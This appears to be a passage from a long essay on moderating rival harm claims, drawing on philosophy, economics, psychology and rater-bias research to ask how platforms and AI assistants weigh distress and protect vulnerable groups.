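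Each side tended to hold broader concepts on its own issues. Among the Americans, liberals gave the examples of homophobia a median rating of 74, against 32 from conservatives. When asked whether various kinds of protest were terrorism, conservatives gave a median rating of 61 and liberals 30. There were exceptions, such as British liberals being more willing than conservatives to call political violence terrorism. Harper and colleagues also surveyed each group only once, so, as they acknowledge, their results cannot show that the concepts are growing. But breadth matters more than growth to a moderator, because it suggests that the two sides of a dispute may apply words like "harm" broadly to different issues.

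Defining harm broadly can backfire. In *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (2023), Dakin, McGrath and colleagues ran five studies that taught 1,819 Americans about bullying, trauma or sexual harassment through either marginal or severe examples. The concepts seemed less serious to people who learned them through marginal examples. Moderators may therefore take a group's gravest complaints less seriously if it describes every offensive post as harm.

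### How moral disagreement becomes perceived harm

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray offer a different explanation, which does not depend on words changing their meaning. People who read the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" conclude that the man did something immoral, even though "gish" is not a real verb. Schein and Gray (2018) argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that people are responding to a template in which somebody acts on purpose and somebody vulnerable suffers. They use "harm" to mean perceived harm, which is whatever seems to fit this template and may or may not be harm in Feinberg's sense.

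In Schein and Gray's theory, seeing an act as harmful makes it seem wrong, and seeing it as wrong makes it seem harmful. *Moralization and Harmification* (Schein and Gray, 2016) describes experiments in which people confronted with bizarre sexual practices went on to judge injuries as more painful and to see more suffering in children's faces. Schein and Gray call this feedback the dyadic loop. A slight sense that something is harmful makes it seem a little wrong, which leads people to notice more harm, and so on.

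A believer who thinks the satire is wicked would then start to see injuries in it, and a former member who thinks the refusal is unjust would start to see injuries in that. Neither has to be lying. Schein and Gray point out that critics of concept creep do the same thing. Suppressing speech once meant jail or a police beating, but some of these critics now apply the term to a social media backlash against someone who told an offensive joke.

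Others doubt that all of morality reduces to harm. A critique published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) raises the possibility that such a simple theory is too good to be true. In a letter in The Psychologist's *Morals and harm* (2016), a reader objects that people argue about abortion mainly over principles, such as a woman's rights, and not over whether a fetus feels pain. Harm is also hard to measure, because a participant who calls an act "harmful" may only mean that it is bad. Schein and Gray concede that early statements of their theory went beyond the evidence.

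Comparing distress is problematic even if thinking something wrong makes it seem only somewhat more harmful. Each group's reported distress would then partly reflect its moral opinion of the post, so a platform that settled the dispute by comparing reports would be counting each side's opinion as evidence for that opinion.

### Competing to have suffered more

Groups may also have a stake in being seen as the greater victim. *When suffering begets suffering* (Noor, Shnabel and colleagues, 2012) reviews research on competitive victimhood, the efforts of groups in violent conflicts to establish that they have suffered more than their adversaries. It concludes that these efforts help conflicts escalate and make them harder to resolve. According to Jankowitz, in *Intergroup struggles over victimhood in violent conflict*, both sides often believe they are the victim, and claims of victimhood often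 come with a denial of what the other side has been through.

*A Whole Other Story* (Adelman, Leidner and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments, with Jewish Israelis, Turkish Kurds and Americans. In the first and third, accounts of a conflict that emphasized the suffering of both groups reduced hostility. An assistant explaining the changing-room dispute could therefore reasonably describe what each side fears.

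It is unclear how far these findings apply to quarrels about posts, since most of the research concerns groups whose members have killed each other. Vollhardt (2025), in *Towards a Conceptual Integration of Collective Victimization Beliefs*, adds that the literatures on victimization use different terms and study different aspects of it, which makes their results hard to combine. A group that is eager to prove it has suffered more is also sometimes right. Still, groups would probably not compete less once a platform began to rule in favor of whichever was more distressed.

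### Coase and the more serious harm

The most direct argument for comparing the two sides comes from economics. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that when A harms B, restraining A harms A, so we should try to avoid the more serious harm. He was objecting to the usual approach, which is to ask how to restrain A. In one of his cases, noise and vibration from a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Stopping the machinery would give the public more doctoring and less confectionery, and Coase thought the question was whether that exchange was worth making.

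Rival harm claims have the same structure, so a moderator cannot settle one simply by siding with whoever complained first.

However, Coase's "harm" includes any loss, whether or not anyone did wrong. A man who sends death threats also loses something when a platform deletes them, but few people would count his loss. Reciprocity therefore shows that both sides lose something, but not that both have a grievance. The losses in Coase's case are also easier to compare than those in disputes about speech, because confectionery and medical advice have prices and there is no market for hurt.

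His approach is more helpful when it draws attention to easier solutions. Perhaps the doctor could see his patients in another room. Similarly, if a reader can mute a subject in two seconds, keeping or removing a post may not be the only options.

### Adding up the distress

Suppose a platform nevertheless takes the advice literally. It asks people about a post, and 200 report distress of 6 out of 10 at seeing it stay up. Another 1,000 report distress of 3 out of 10 at the prospect of its removal. The obvious way to combine these figures is:

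total distress = number of people × average rating

In total, the post causes 1,200 points of distress and removing it would cause 3,000, so the platform should keep it. But if the platform compares averages, it should remove the post, because the average is 6 points for the post and 3 for its removal. The table shows both results and how changes to the reports or the counting rules affect them.

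| Method | Distress at the post | Distress at removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 200 × 6 = 1,200 | 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 | Keep |
| Average | 6 | 3 | Remove |
| Sum, after the first group doubles its reports and rates them 10 | 400 × 10 = 4,000 | 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 | Remove |
| Sum, if the original members of both groups all answer 10 | 200 × 10 = 2,000 | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 | Keep |
| Sum of direct distress only | 50 × 6 = 300 | 100 × 3 = 300 | Tie |

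The first two methods both have drawbacks. The average ignores the size of each group, so one person at 10 would outweigh a thousand at 3. The sum can let mild annoyance in a large group outweigh the worst distress in a smaller one. A thousand people at 3 would total 3,000 points, while 299 people at 10 would total only 2,990. To choose between the methods, the platform has to decide how much intensity matters compared with the number of people affected, and it can't learn that from the survey.

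Both methods also assume that a point represents the same amount of distress for everybody. If each point from the first group represented two and a half times as much distress as a point from the second, the sums would be equal. Nobody knows how to check this assumption, and the two groups may well use the scale differently, given how differently Harper and colleagues' participants applied the same concepts.

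The first group can reverse the result by exaggerating both its ratings and its number of reports. If its 200 members all answer 10, their total is 2,000, and if they double their reports but keep their ratings at 6, it is 2,400. Neither is enough, but doing both brings the total to 4,000, and the group wins. With enough recruits, it could win without inflating its ratings, since 600 reports at 6 total 3,600. Ratings are capped at 10 but the number of reports is not, so a group that can recruit people has an advantage over one that merely feels strongly.

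The second group can learn to exaggerate too. Once everyone answers 10, the ratings carry no information, the averages are equal, and the larger group always has the higher sum. As ratings inflate, people who honestly report a 3 lose influence. The platform could prevent the doubling by surveying a random sample of users instead of counting whoever comes forward, but that wouldn't prevent the inflated ratings.

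### Whose distress counts

John Stuart Mill would have objected to weighing the two groups' distress against each other. In *On Liberty*, he describes a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, answers that they disregard his by persisting in their worship. Both sides claim harm, but Mill sees "no parity between the feeling of a person for his own opinion" and the feeling of someone offended that he holds it, any more than between an owner's wish to keep his purse and a thief's wish to take it.

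Mill's comparison between being offended by someone's opinion and wanting to steal their purse depends on our already knowing who owns the purse. Ownership is clear when someone just holds a belief, since one person's opinion can hardly belong to another. It is less clear when someone posts about other people, who may feel that their own standing is at stake. So Mill's argument is strongest against distress at the mere existence of an opinion, and weaker when somebody aims the opinion at a person who did not ask to hear it.

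Giving little weight to offense at another person's opinion also protects both sides. In the two-reports case, each author is offended by the other's opinion, so under this rule the platform should keep both posts.

Ronald Dworkin generalized the idea in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). BLTC Research's *Preference* summarizes his distinction between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that a society that treats people as equals should not count external preferences, because doing so counts some people twice. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater, and some residents who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If their votes count, each swimmer benefits from his admirers' preferences as well as his own.

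The last row of the table applies a similar rule. Suppose that 50 of the 200 people upset by the post came across it or were its targets, and that 100 of the 1,000 upset by its removal wrote it or wanted to read it. Everyone else is upset only by knowing that the post exists, or that a company might take it down. This bare-knowledge offense makes up three-quarters of the first group's total and nine-tenths of the second's. Excluding it leaves each side with 300 points.

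The tie is useful because it shows how much of the original gap came from people with no direct involvement. But one more directly affected person would break it, so both groups would have a reason to reclassify their members as directly affected. Someone who has only heard about a post can easily look at it and then report having seen it. The tie also depends on direct distress being no more intense than the rest, which seems unlikely. If the 50 rated their distress at 8, they would outweigh the 100 by 400 to 300. The first group also still has the higher average, 6 to 3.

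The line between personal and external preferences is also hard to draw. A father who worries about what the by-sex post means for his trans daughter has a preference about what happens to someone else, yet few people would call him a busybody. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats altruistic and antisocial preferences as one topic and personal preferences based on external ones as another. An example of the second is a user who no longer enjoys a platform because people he despises are on it. He is talking about his own enjoyment, but it depends on his wish that they were elsewhere.

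Dworkin's *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) distinguishes two ways of opposing censorship. The goal-based strategy argues that censorship would have worse consequences in the long run. The rights-based strategy, which he favored, holds that censorship can be wrong even if the pornography leaves the community worse off. On that view, a removal could wrong the author even if the first group had honestly reached 4,000 points.

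### Two readers and one book

So far the difficulties have come from measuring distress, but Amartya Sen found one that arises even if we measure nothing. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he imagines two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either one of them reads it or nobody does. Econlib sets out their preferences, which are as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
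|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd thinks it would do Prude good.

Two modest principles can be used to rank the outcomes. The first is that people should decide what they themselves read. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. The second is the Pareto principle, which holds that society should prefer one outcome to another if everyone does. Both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

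Together, these judgments form a cycle. Prude reading the book is better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Prude reading it. Whatever society chooses, another option is better according to one of the principles.

The same problem can arise between a devout believer and the former member over the satire. Suppose the believer would rather read it herself than let it feed the former member's contempt, and the former member thinks the believer needs it more than she does. Sen's problem arises only when each person cares more about whether the other reads the work than about whether she reads it herself, and most disputes are simpler. A more typical believer wants nobody to read the satire, herself least of all, while the former member mainly wants to read it. The circle then disappears, and both principles allow the former member to read it and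 the believer to leave it alone.

The paradox shows that meddlesome preferences can cause trouble even when everybody agrees. If we let Prude and Lewd's agreement decide, Prude reads a book that he would rather nobody read, and Lewd goes without it, though he wants to read it. Sen concluded that liberty depends more on people respecting one another's choices than on any rule for combining preferences. Another response keeps the Pareto principle but applies it only when people choose the general rules about who decides what. A platform's users might all agree to a rule that lets people choose their own reading, even if some would like an exception for a particular book.

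### When distress is a good sign

Jeremy Waldron (1987) doubts that distress should always count as a negative. In *Mill and the value of moral distress*, he asks whether Mill should have counted as harm the distress people feel at merely knowing that others hold opinions or live in ways they consider immoral. He argues that the answer lies in Mill's reasons for wanting liberty, rather than in an analysis of the word "harm". Mill thought that societies improve when people confront opposing moral views and lose their complacency. Losing it is often painful, so Waldron concludes that Mill must have regarded this kind of distress as a good thing.

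If so, a platform can't simply subtract the 200 people's distress from the value of the post, since some of them may be upset because it has made them think. Waldron's argument does not lead to the absurd conclusion that the platform should promote whatever upsets the most people. Mill valued the confrontation itself, and distress is only a sign that one may be taking place.

Distress is not a very reliable sign that a post has given someone an idea to consider. The first serious challenge to someone's view of single-sex spaces may make her less complacent, but the hundredth copy of the same slogan probably won't. Insults can also hurt a great deal without giving anyone an idea to consider. Some of the distress the 1,000 feel at the prospect of removal may also come from having to consider why others find the post objectionable. The platform would need to know what each person's distress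 was about, which it can't learn from a rating between 1 and 10.

### The case for counting distress anyway

AI systems should consider distress as well as what a post contains, mainly because distress is evidence. People often feel that something is wrong before anyone else has a name for it. Psychologists once used "abuse" only for physical and sexual mistreatment, and in the 2021 review, Haslam's group counted the recognition of serious neglect as a problem among the benefits of concept creep. Haslam told the New Statesman (2022) that a broader definition of harm may leave people less resilient, but he also described the expansion as humane. Harper and colleagues cite an argument by Niemi and Young that broader concepts help disadvantaged groups describe how others victimize them. Whether such groups should also get extra weight is a separate question.

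A moderator who receives 200 reports of distress about a post should read it again. It may contain a coded threat she missed, or it may be the fortieth post its author has sent to the same person. If she finds nothing like this, the 200 people are still upset, but their distress probably does not come from a harm the platform overlooked.

Distress is also bad in itself, even when nobody has wronged the person who feels it, and a platform can sometimes reduce it without taking anything from anyone else. For example, the platform could stop recommending posts about changing rooms to people who have muted the subject. An assistant writing the satire could drop a sneer that adds nothing to the joke. Nobody has to compare the two groups' suffering in these cases, because neither group loses anything.

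People may exaggerate their distress if a platform acts on it, but exaggeration has much less effect when moderators treat reports as evidence rather than votes. Another 200 reports on top of the first 200 would double the vote count, but they add almost no evidence once the moderator has reread the post, and a distress rating of 10 doesn't mean the post contains a threat.

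## Whether less powerful groups should get more protection

A platform that treats distress as evidence still has to decide whether to give the two groups equal protection from the start. One group may belong to a secure majority, and the other to a minority that employers turn away and vandals target. Some people think a fair system would apply the same rule to both, while others think it would protect the minority more. People in both camps say they want equal treatment, and both can be sincere, because the phrase has several meanings.

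### Three meanings of equal treatment

A system satisfies same-answer equality if its answer stays the same when only the group's name changes. It satisfies counterpart equality if people on opposite sides of a dispute get comparable answers to corresponding requests. It satisfies equal security if members of different groups are about equally protected once we count the disadvantages they already have, even if this requires a stricter rule for speech about some groups.

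These lead to different conclusions in the satire case. Suppose the former member grew up in a small religion whose followers often lose jobs because of their faith, and the assistant's draft includes a joke that nobody who believes the creation story should handle a company's accounts.

Under same-answer equality, the assistant should keep the joke if it would keep it in a satire of the country's largest religion. Counterpart equality instead compares the request with one from a believer who wants a satire of people who leave the religion and then mock it. An assistant that mocks every religion but turns this believer down meets same-answer equality but not counterpart equality. Equal security may require the assistant to break same-answer equality deliberately, by cutting the joke about the small religion and keeping the one about the large religion, since few employers turn away members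 of the majority for their faith.

Defenders of equal security can reply that the same words rarely affect two groups in the same way. For example, a slur for white people usually gives less offense than slurs for minorities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* describes a dispute about why. The philosopher Chris Hom thinks that a slur's meaning includes the racist beliefs and practices behind it, which are far more virulent for some groups than for others. Robin Jeshion doubts that a single word can mean so much, but she also counts history and social setting among the reasons some slurs offend more.

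### Punching up and punching down

Comedians have a popular version of the unequal rule, which distinguishes jokes that "punch up" at people with more power than the joker from jokes that "punch down" at people with less. The American cartoonist Garry Trudeau drew this distinction in a 2015 speech, three months after gunmen murdered staff of the French satirical weekly *Charlie Hebdo*, which had published cartoons of Muhammad. The Atlantic's *Why Garry Trudeau Is Wrong About Charlie Hebdo* quotes him as saying that satire "punches up" at authority and accusing *Charlie Hebdo* of "punching downward" at "a powerless, disenfranchised minority".

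Malik (2015), in *This Is Not a Post About Free Speech*, agrees that satire is best aimed at the powerful, but he sees this as a moral goal, not a reason for censorship. He also thinks Trudeau mistook the target, because attacking Islam is not the same as attacking Muslims. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, asked which criticisms of a religion Trudeau would condemn, and whether they included any that someone could label "punching down". An essay in The Point's *Punching Down* objects that people who call a joke unfunny because it punches down are confusing comedy with justice. This objection seems right about what is funny, but an assistant also has to decide whether to write the joke, and justice may well be relevant to that decision.

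The rule against punching down is also hard for an AI assistant to apply, because it isn't clear who counts as the joker. If it is the company that built the assistant, nearly every joke punches down. The user could count as the joker instead, but the assistant seldom has information about how much power the user has.

### Adding to other disadvantages

The more careful case for unequal protection starts from the claim that hostile speech adds to what a vulnerable group already suffers. A rumor that someone steals annoys a wealthy retiree, but it may get a cleaner fired. Similarly, a post calling a group dishonest may do much more harm to people whom employers already suspect than to people whom employers trust.

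Katharine Gelber and Luke McNamara interviewed people who had been targets of hate speech and found, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the harms build up and often last. Other scholars describe targets who change their behavior to avoid further abuse, and so take less part in public life. This withdrawal is a harm, just as it is when people give things up because of threats.

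Interviews with targets can show that these harms occur, but not that the same words would harm members of a secure group less. Bennett (2016), in *The Harm in Hate Speech*, complains that later advocates of regulation took for granted the harms that earlier scholars had postulated. It is still plausible that members of secure groups are harmed less, because someone who hears an insult once a year can dismiss it more easily than someone who hears it every week.

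Harm that builds up across many posts is hard to address when a moderator judges one post at a time. Each post may do too little damage to justify removal, even if a thousand of them drive people off the platform. But if she removes the thousandth post because of the other 999, she penalizes its author for what other people wrote.

### Waldron's argument from dignity

In *Dignity and Defamation*, Waldron (2010) offers a different reason for protecting minorities, based on dignity. He uses the word to mean a person's status as a member of society in good standing. People rely on that status when they enter a shop or apply for a job, because they need some assurance that others will treat them decently. Posters that call a minority criminal or subhuman undermine that assurance. Waldron worries more about lasting, visible speech of this kind than about a shouted insult.

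He describes several ways to attack a group's standing. One is a defamatory claim of fact, such as a leaflet in which Joseph Beauharnais, a Chicago white supremacist, blamed Black people for "rapes, robberies, knives, guns and marijuana". Another is degrading imagery, such as posters in an English town that depicted Black Britons as apes. A third is a notice of exclusion, such as "Christians only".

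Waldron distinguishes offense from all of these. He thinks a well-drafted law should forbid a published claim that all Muslims are terrorists but should not protect the Prophet, the Koran or the group's creed from attack, however much the attack hurts. In Feinberg's terms, Waldron is claiming that hate speech is a harm because it sets back an interest in equal standing. Most of the former member's satire falls outside Waldron's argument because it concerns doctrine. The joke about company accounts comes closer to falling within it because it is about whether believers are fit to hold a job.

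Waldron gives a historical reason for special concern about minorities. Governments used to prosecute their critics for sedition, and courts used to punish insults to Christianity. Waldron argues that most people now think such prosecutions are wrong because the state has grown strong enough to withstand criticism and religion has become a private matter. He doesn't think minorities are similarly secure, and he calls their equal standing in the United States "a recent and fragile achievement".

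However, his argument does not require a rule that lists the groups it protects. Illinois convicted Beauharnais under a law that covered citizens of any race, color, creed or religion, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1952. A ban on calling any group subhuman applies to everyone but helps most the people whose standing is least secure. For the worst speech, same-answer equality and equal security lead to much the same rule. They conflict over milder material like the accounts joke, because a line that is harmless to one group might reinforce discrimination against another.

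Seglow (2016), in *Hate Speech, Dignity and Self-Respect*, objects to Waldron that people's standing depends on many things besides speech. For example, a believer whose employer obeys a strong discrimination law may have little to fear from a rude poster. Seglow adds that speakers have dignity too, and that the case for free speech rests partly on it, so Waldron still has to weigh one side's dignity against the other's.

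### The silencing argument

Hostile speech may also make it harder for its targets to speak. The philosopher Rae Langton developed this argument about pornography, using J. L. Austin's distinction between what a person says, what she does in saying it, and what happens as a result. When a woman says "no" to a man's advances, she utters a word, she refuses by uttering it, and, if all goes well, he stops. Langton argued that pornography can teach men to hear "no" as part of a sexual script. A man who has learned this doesn't recognize the woman's "no" as a refusal, so she hasn't managed to refuse even though she said the right word.

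The legal scholar Charles Lawrence argued that racist speech leads audiences to discount ideas from a stigmatized group, and that a slur shouted at someone can leave them too shocked to answer.

If this is right, both sides of the dispute have an interest in free speech. Langton and Hornsby (1998), in *Free Speech and Illocution*, argue that "speech" in "free speech" should include the things people do with words, such as refusing. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, describes free speech as protecting and enabling "speech acts that matter". A moderator who removes a racist post would then be limiting one person's speech to protect another's, which is easier to defend than limiting it to protect somebody's comfort.

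Philosophers disagree about how this works. Samia Hesni, for instance, rejects the distinction between failing to perform an act, such as refusing, and performing it without the desired effect. Langton's claim that pornography ranks women as inferior also depends on whether pornography has the authority to do so, according to the MIT lecture notes *Langton*. A tennis official's call of "Fault!" counts because of his position. One anonymous post has very little authority, but an assistant that gives millions of people the same answer might have a good deal. The argument may therefore apply more to what an assistant habitually writes than to what any one user posts.

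In the two-reports case, both sides can make the silencing argument. One kind of silencing occurs when listeners wrongly take a speaker to be insincere. Readers may dismiss a trans woman's fear as a political tactic, and they may dismiss another woman's fear of sharing a changing room as an excuse for prejudice. To choose between them, a platform would have to know whose fear its readers discount more, which could vary by forum. Langton's word "enabling" suggests that an assistant could, without choosing between them, help each woman explain what she is afraid of so that the other side takes it seriously.

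### The case for one rule

Ronald Dworkin thought the law should give no group extra protection from insult. In *The Right to Ridicule*, Dworkin (2006) argued that nobody in a democracy has a right not to be offended, "however powerful or impotent" they are. His reason matters to minorities in particular because it concerns the legitimacy of laws that protect them. If a law against discrimination at work passes, people who opposed it have to obey it. Dworkin thought a community could legitimately demand this only if it had let them argue against the law in their own way, including with insults and ridicule. Letting them argue only politely would not be enough, because a joke restated politely no longer expresses the same thing.

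Waldron replies that with enough safeguards the loss of legitimacy is "vanishingly small", according to his article's abstract. He would also restrict bans to matters that society has settled, such as race.

In *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, Dworkin answered that questions of racial dignity seem less settled than they did decades ago. He also thought that governments owe citizens equal concern, but that citizens don't owe it to each other. He was deeply offended by the common belief that atheists cannot be trusted because they have no basis for morality, since it denied his status as a moral agent. He argued that no law could rest on that opinion, but that other people had a right to hold and express it.

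The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker defended a similar conclusion, arguing that respecting people as autonomous means letting them express their own values, including hateful ones.

These arguments support viewpoint neutrality, the principle that a rule may restrict when, where or how people speak but not which opinions they express. Under a neutral rule, both posts about changing rooms stay up. Waldron's position probably leads to the same result, because the changing-room question is plainly unsettled. He would have more reason to object if the post in favor of dividing changing rooms by sex said that trans women are predators. The post actually says that letting them in puts women at risk, which some readers will take as an attack on trans women's standing and others as a prediction about a policy.

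Critics reply that a neutral rule can still favor the majority. For example, a platform might remove "outrageous" posts from all sides equally. But what counts as outrageous depends on social norms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unfair for a minority to have little say in setting them. The platform might then remove an angry post written in a minority's own idiom but keep a contemptuous one written in careful prose. Howard (2021) describes another common criticism, that free speech is only one value and must be balanced against the equality, dignity and security of marginalized citizens. Dworkin rejected balancing altogether because he thought a government should not enforce an official view of how citizens should regard each other.

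But Dworkin's argument is about governments, and he did not think publishers had to print everything the law allows. He thought British and most American newspapers had been right, on balance, not to reprint the Danish cartoons of Muhammad, because more people might have died and many Muslims would have felt genuine pain. An assistant could therefore decline the accounts joke without violating his principle. A company that wants to be neutral needs its own reason, such as keeping the trust of users who disagree.

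### Do bans reduce the harm?

Even if vulnerable groups suffer more from hostile speech, extra restrictions may not help them. Nadine Strossen, a law professor who opposes censorship, says there is "no correlation" between strong hate speech laws and progress against discrimination and violence, according to Claremont McKenna College's *Leading censorship opponent says First Amendment advocates must also speak against hate*. FIRE, an American free speech group, points out that the Nazis came to power even though the Weimar Republic strictly enforced such laws.

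This is fairly weak evidence. Countries with serious ethnic conflict may be more likely to pass such laws, which could hide any benefit. The laws did not stop the Nazis in Weimar Germany, but we don't know what would have happened without the laws. The evidence for the other side is also incomplete. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Harm in Hate Speech* observes that Waldron argues mainly from plausible moral intuitions. He gives reasons to value assurance but doesn't measure how much of it a ban restores.

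There are clearer examples of governments turning these laws against the wrong people. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes a Kenyan columnist who says his government prosecutes opposition critics for hate speech. Strossen notes, in a passage that Waldron quotes, that the Illinois law had been "a weapon for harassment of the Jehovah's Witnesses", a minority badly in need of protection, before the state used it against Beauharnais.

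Dworkin also doubted that a ban could be both narrow and useful. Waldron's clearest examples compare people to vermin, but Dworkin thought that no party seeking wide support would talk like that. It would be more likely to say that immigration will destroy the native culture. A ban on only the crudest speech would miss this claim, but extending the ban to include it would also prohibit a lot of political argument. Anyone writing a policy for a moderation classifier faces the same dilemma.

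### A majority in one country and a minority in another

Reason's *Garry Trudeau on Charlie Hebdo* (2015) reprinted a 1979 Trudeau cartoon featuring an employee of the Iranian government and asked, "Punching up or down?" At the time, theocracy was rising in Iran, and hostility to Muslims was rising in the United States.

An assistant used in both countries faces the same question. If it treats Muslims as vulnerable everywhere, it will refuse to help an Iranian mock the clerics who govern her. In HuffPost, Greg Lukianoff warned that international laws against "defamation of religion" would let religious majorities silence dissenters. Ranking groups separately for each country would help, but an exile in Paris may be writing for readers in Tehran, and her joke may spread in France.

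A defender of equal security can answer that protection should depend on the target's position among the text's likely readers, not the group's position worldwide. That is a better rule, but it requires the assistant to know who the readers are. A single rule for all groups doesn't require this, but it treats a joke about hiring Muslims the same way whether the joke is idle or helps to keep people out of work.

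### Dissenters inside a minority

The former member is part of a minority within a minority. If the assistant protects her old religion from satire because it is small, it also protects the religion's leaders from her criticism.

Malik argues that this happens often. Critics called Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses* hate speech, and Sikh critics said the same of Gurpreet Kaur Bhatti's play *Behzti*. He thinks Western liberals who treat the angriest believers as speaking for their community betray the progressives inside it. He cites an article by the critic Kaelen Wilson-Goldie about artists and writers in Muslim-majority countries. Many of them criticized the *Charlie Hebdo* cartoons, but few thought the magazine should not have published them.

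Waldron's distinction between people and their beliefs solves much of this problem because it leaves doctrines and leaders open to mockery. But a dissenter may also want to mock ordinary believers, including her own relatives. The single rule has a weakness too, because an assistant following it would write the same satire for a former member and for a man who wants to drive believers out of town, and it usually can't tell which of them is asking.

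### Two disadvantaged groups

In the two-reports case, women and trans women can both point to violence and discrimination. If a platform ranked either group as more vulnerable, it would come close to deciding the changing-room dispute before anyone had argued it. The platform could give both groups extra protection, but if it did so by removing any speech that either group found threatening, it would remove both posts.

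In an older example, Illinois authorities prosecuted Jehovah's Witnesses for what a federal court called "bitter and virulent attacks" on the Roman Catholic Church. American Catholics had themselves long faced prejudice. Defenders of equal security could say that a platform should protect each group from attacks on its basic standing and let the rest of the argument continue. That seems sensible, but defenders of one rule would recommend the same thing.

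### Who would rank the groups

Someone must decide which groups count as vulnerable, and sympathetic people have got this badly wrong. In The Atlantic, David Frum recalls E. L. Godkin, who edited *The Nation* after the American Civil War. Godkin saw himself as a progressive and wanted to defend the underdog, which he decided was the defeated white South. He condemned the Ku Klux Klan's murders only as he would condemn cholera, as the product of bad conditions, and he described most freed slaves with open contempt.

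Groups also dispute how they rank in power. Salon's *Right-wing media's big con* (2015), a reply to Frum and others, accuses privileged conservatives of posing as underdogs. Influential people will also put pressure on whoever does the ranking. FIRE expects officials to enforce vague speech laws according to the values of significant interest groups, and a company worried about bad publicity could easily do the same.

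The best answer to these worries is that refusing to rank groups doesn't remove the existing ranking. Auditors who compared the groups that models will joke about found that systems can favor some groups without anyone announcing it. Written rules can also do this openly, as Meta's do in their exceptions on gender and sexual orientation. An explicit ranking at least gives people something to criticize. But a mistaken ranking in a widely used assistant would affect millions of conversations, and the groups it wrongly rated among the most powerful might have the least influence over correcting it.

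A model also has to apply any ranking of groups to individuals. Figures on income, health or violence describe groups, but a particular request may come from a poor member of the majority who wants to mock a rich member of a minority. The model can't check what users say about themselves, and if it wrote certain jokes only for members of a group, some people would falsely claim to belong.

An AI system often has better evidence about what a joke says than about how much power a group has. If a joke about accounts suggests that a religion's followers are unfit for a job, the system can see that in the text, and it may know that those followers have trouble finding work in the country the user mentions. It could then suggest a joke about the religion's creation story that leaves out the accounts, without deciding how powerful the religion is compared with all the others.

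## Whose judgment of offensiveness the systems learn

A model learns to spot contempt in a joke about believers largely from raters' labels, or from the scores that people and other models give its answers. So a company that declines to rank groups in its written rules may still favor one through which raters it chooses and how it settles their disagreements.

### What a majority vote discards

Several people usually rate each text, and developers have often reduced their answers to a single label by taking the majority view or the average. Suppose seven raters from one group and three from another read a post, and one of the seven and all three of the others call it offensive. The vote is 6 to 4 against, so the training data lists the post as not offensive. The label does not record that every member of the smaller group objected, so the classifier is trained without that information.

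If each group counts equally, the share of raters who find the post offensive becomes the average of the two groups' shares:

½ × 1/7 + ½ × 3/3 ≈ 57%

The same ten answers now make the post offensive. More generally, if the smaller group has weight *w*, between 0 and 1, then:

share offended = (1 − *w*) × 1/7 + *w*

This exceeds one half when *w* is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. The three raters make up 30 percent of the pool, so a simple vote goes against them. No one could determine the right weight by reading the post more carefully.

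If the four objectors were a random mix of people, errors like this would tend to cancel out over thousands of posts, but they don't when the same group is repeatedly outvoted. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that majority labels can systematically under-represent minority raters.

Majority voting is particularly ill-suited to rival harm claims. In the two-reports case, suppose that seven of ten raters belong to one group and find only the by-identity post offensive, while the other three belong to the opposing group and find only the by-sex post offensive. The raters would label the by-identity post offensive and clear the by-sex post, each by 7 to 3. A classifier trained on such votes would learn the larger group's judgments, and if the group sizes were reversed, it would learn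 the opposite labels.

### Early evidence on raters

The raters' beliefs may matter more than the groups they belong to. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive the same 15 posts were and to answer questions about their own attitudes. Some of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), while those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to find them more offensive (0.45). Race made a smaller difference. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59.

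A second study resembled ordinary label collection more closely. In it, 173 raters judged 571 posts, and each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. Again, people who scored higher on racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive.

Such raters were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic (rude, hateful or abusive). A classifier trained on many of their ratings could therefore miss some attacks on Black users while flagging those users' own harmless posts. Sap and colleagues found signs of this in Perspective API, a popular toxicity classifier. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs.

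Raters are also poor at guessing what offends their political opponents. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues collected ratings of 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. They said whether the comment offended them and whether it would offend people with other political loyalties, a judgment the researchers called vicarious offense.

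Republicans were the worst at predicting what would offend the other groups, and Democrats and Independents were also bad at predicting what would offend Republicans. They largely agreed with each other about what Republicans would find offensive, but Republicans' own answers often differed. This is a problem for companies that check label quality by whether raters agree, since a team of Democrats and Independents could pass that check while being consistently wrong about Republicans.

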